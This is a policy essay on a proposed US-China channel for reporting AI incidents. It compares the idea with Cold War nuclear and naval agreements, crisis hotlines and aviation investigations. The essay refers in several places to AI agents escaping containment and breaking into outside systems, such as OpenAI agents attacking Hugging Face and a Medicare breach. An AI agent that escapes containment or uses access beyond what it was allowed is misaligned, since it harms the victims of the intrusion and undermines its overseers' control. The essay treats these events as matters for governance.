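Some US states require companies to report incidents, but the federal government does not, and two bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but doesn't require them to tell a regulator or set deadlines. A new federal "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report incidents, but it can't enforce them. The government also has little capacity to check what companies say. Its AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90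 million for its British counterpart, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington does, but it has divided that power among several ministries and agencies. Many of China's best technical experts work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal records. Lee and Hedlin therefore recommend that China bring its experts and its legal powers together. For the United States, they recommend binding rules on testing and outside auditors whom the companies themselves don't choose or pay.

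Their objection is serious. On the day of the Medicare breach, an American official with a perfect line to Canberra would have had nothing to report. But the channel doesn't have to wait for every reform. OpenAI told Australia about four weeks after documenting the breach. A law requiring it to tell Washington immediately could have removed most of that delay, though it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

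The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report. Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold gives the two sides practice and builds a record of honesty. But OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, so officials who had to pass on every one might overlook an important notice.

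### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In an agreement that they signed on 30 September 1971, each promised to:

- keep improving its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons
- tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might detonate a weapon and create a risk of war, and try to make the weapon harmless
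- tell the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk
- announce missile launches in advance if the missile would leave its own territory in the other's direction.

A country that detects a strange radar signal has a duty to report it, even if it didn't cause the danger. An AI agreement could include a similar duty. A country that found an intruder in its power grid would describe it to its rival and ask whether the rival recognised the agent. A quick answer might still be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI didn't know at first that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

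Little public information exists about how often either superpower reported an accident under the agreement. In October 1986, a fire broke out near Bermuda on K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. By the next day, Moscow had told Washington about the fire and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Moscow's account was credible partly because American aircraft could watch the submarine on the surface. But the cause remained in dispute, with some Soviet officers blaming a collision with an American submarine and the US Navy denying it.

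The agreement did not provide for inspections, and each government judged for itself whether an incident created a risk of war. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents has a similar weakness.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, blocking each other's way and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, use standard signals when manoeuvring near each other, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. They exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review them.

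Naval officers generally credit the agreement with making such encounters less common. The meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An officer who gave a false explanation one year would have to face the same people the next, so the regular meetings gave officers more reason to protect their credibility.

The agreement set no fixed distance between ships and didn't cover submerged submarines. It also couldn't settle disputes over where ships were allowed to sail. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the Americans' right to sail there. AI engineers could hold similar annual reviews, but they would start with less evidence than the naval officers, who could see the other ship turn.

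### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but neither has been reliable in a crisis.

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Jiang Zemin didn't take President Clinton's calls for about a week. Washington said that the CIA had used outdated maps and picked the wrong building. It sent an envoy to Beijing to explain, the CIA dismissed one employee, and the United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. China took the money but rejected the explanation, and many Chinese still think the bombing was deliberate. Compensation and punishment may not persuade a rival if the mistake itself seems incredible.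 Beijing found it hard to believe that such advanced armed forces could be using an old map, and it might find an accident at a leading AI laboratory equally hard to believe.

When a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats couldn't reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Beijing had called the balloon a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials insisted it carried surveillance equipment, but some later thought the wind really had changed its path, so Beijing's account may have been true about the route even if it was false about the purpose.

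Beijing's refusals were probably more political than technical. A leader may want time to agree on a position with colleagues, or may not want to reward an act that China is protesting. Some Chinese officers also think crisis rules encourage American forces to take risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

A channel for AI incidents could avoid some of these problems because leaders don't need to talk for a warning to get through. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a newsletter article by logogram, proposes a dedicated line because the existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, procedures and resilience. Technical staff could send the agent's network addresses and the passwords it had stolen, and the other side could block both before any politician had decided what to believe. Leaders would still have to talk if an agent got into something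 as sensitive as a nuclear command system.

### Preparing before an accident

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would each make their own systems safer for their own reasons and exchange information about threats and testing methods without binding agreements. He expects American officials to learn from these exchanges whether their Chinese counterparts understand a risk and have worked seriously on it, which is hard to fake in a detailed discussion. He doesn't expect the exchanges to produce trust in the other side's intentions. Some methods for testing dangerous abilities also help people build those abilities, so he would share only methods that clearly favour safety. For example, he would want even a rival to adopt a method that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

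These exchanges could help officials judge a later notice. If American engineers already knew how a Chinese laboratory isolated its agents, they could check whether its account of an escape made technical sense. But knowing more could also make them more suspicious, because a laboratory that had convinced them its isolation was excellent would have more trouble explaining how an agent got out.

Unofficial talks can help countries agree on what terms mean. The Tsinghua and Brookings experts have held 14 rounds of discussions and published three reports on AI terms, according to Xiao and colleagues. Common definitions would reduce one kind of misunderstanding, for example if one country used "loss of control" for any unauthorised action and the other used it only for a system that nobody could stop. But the experts can't make commitments for their governments. People who join such talks for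 years are also likely to be more open to cooperation than the officials who would receive a notice.

Aviation offers a model for joint investigations. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, opposes slowing AI down but has suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. International aviation rules also let the country that built an aircraft take part when another country investigates a crash. After a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in 2022, American specialists helped recover data from its flight recorders, but three years later China had not published a final report. With AI, the victim's country would want its investigators inside the laboratory that ran the agent, and few governments would let a rival's experts in. Both countries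 might accept investigators from a third country.

A laboratory can also publish its own investigation alongside one by outsiders, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack. Science and Technology Daily's sober coverage shows that such reports can reach Chinese readers. If companies released them in English and Chinese at the same time, readers would depend less on translators who leave out awkward passages, and Chinese engineers could check the technical details. Translation wouldn't make the evidence more independent, though, since the outsiders worked from records that OpenAI held.

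### The case against sending notices

Sceptics can point out that a notice reveals weaknesses on both sides. It shows the rival what a laboratory's most advanced agents can do and how its containment failed. It may also alert the rival's hackers to a flaw that other organisations haven't repaired. Triolo thinks an incident channel could be useful in tense periods, but that whether it survived would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could limit the first message to what the victim needs to stop the damage, but a notice with less detail would give the victim less reason to believe it.

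A channel for confessions could also invite false ones. A government whose spies were about to be caught could blame a runaway AI agent and hope that the rival would stop investigating. It could also report an intrusion that never happened, to see which computers the rival checked. The best protection is to treat a confession as a reason to investigate. If Beijing always checked the evidence before accepting an American explanation, a false confession would gain Washington little and would give Chinese investigators a claim to test.

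It is harder to stop a rival from using notices to assign blame. OpenAI's public admissions were enough for Chinese social media to promote a hashtag about the company losing control of its model, and an official notice would be even better material. American companies have also had far more known escapes than Chinese companies, so Washington might send dozens of notices and receive almost none, and each side could interpret the imbalance in its own favour.

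The two governments could keep the notices confidential, but some would probably leak. They could also agree to report every three months, even when they knew of no incidents. A Chinese report of no incidents would not prove there had been none. But if an Australian or German victim later traced an agent to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have to explain a false statement rather than just its silence.
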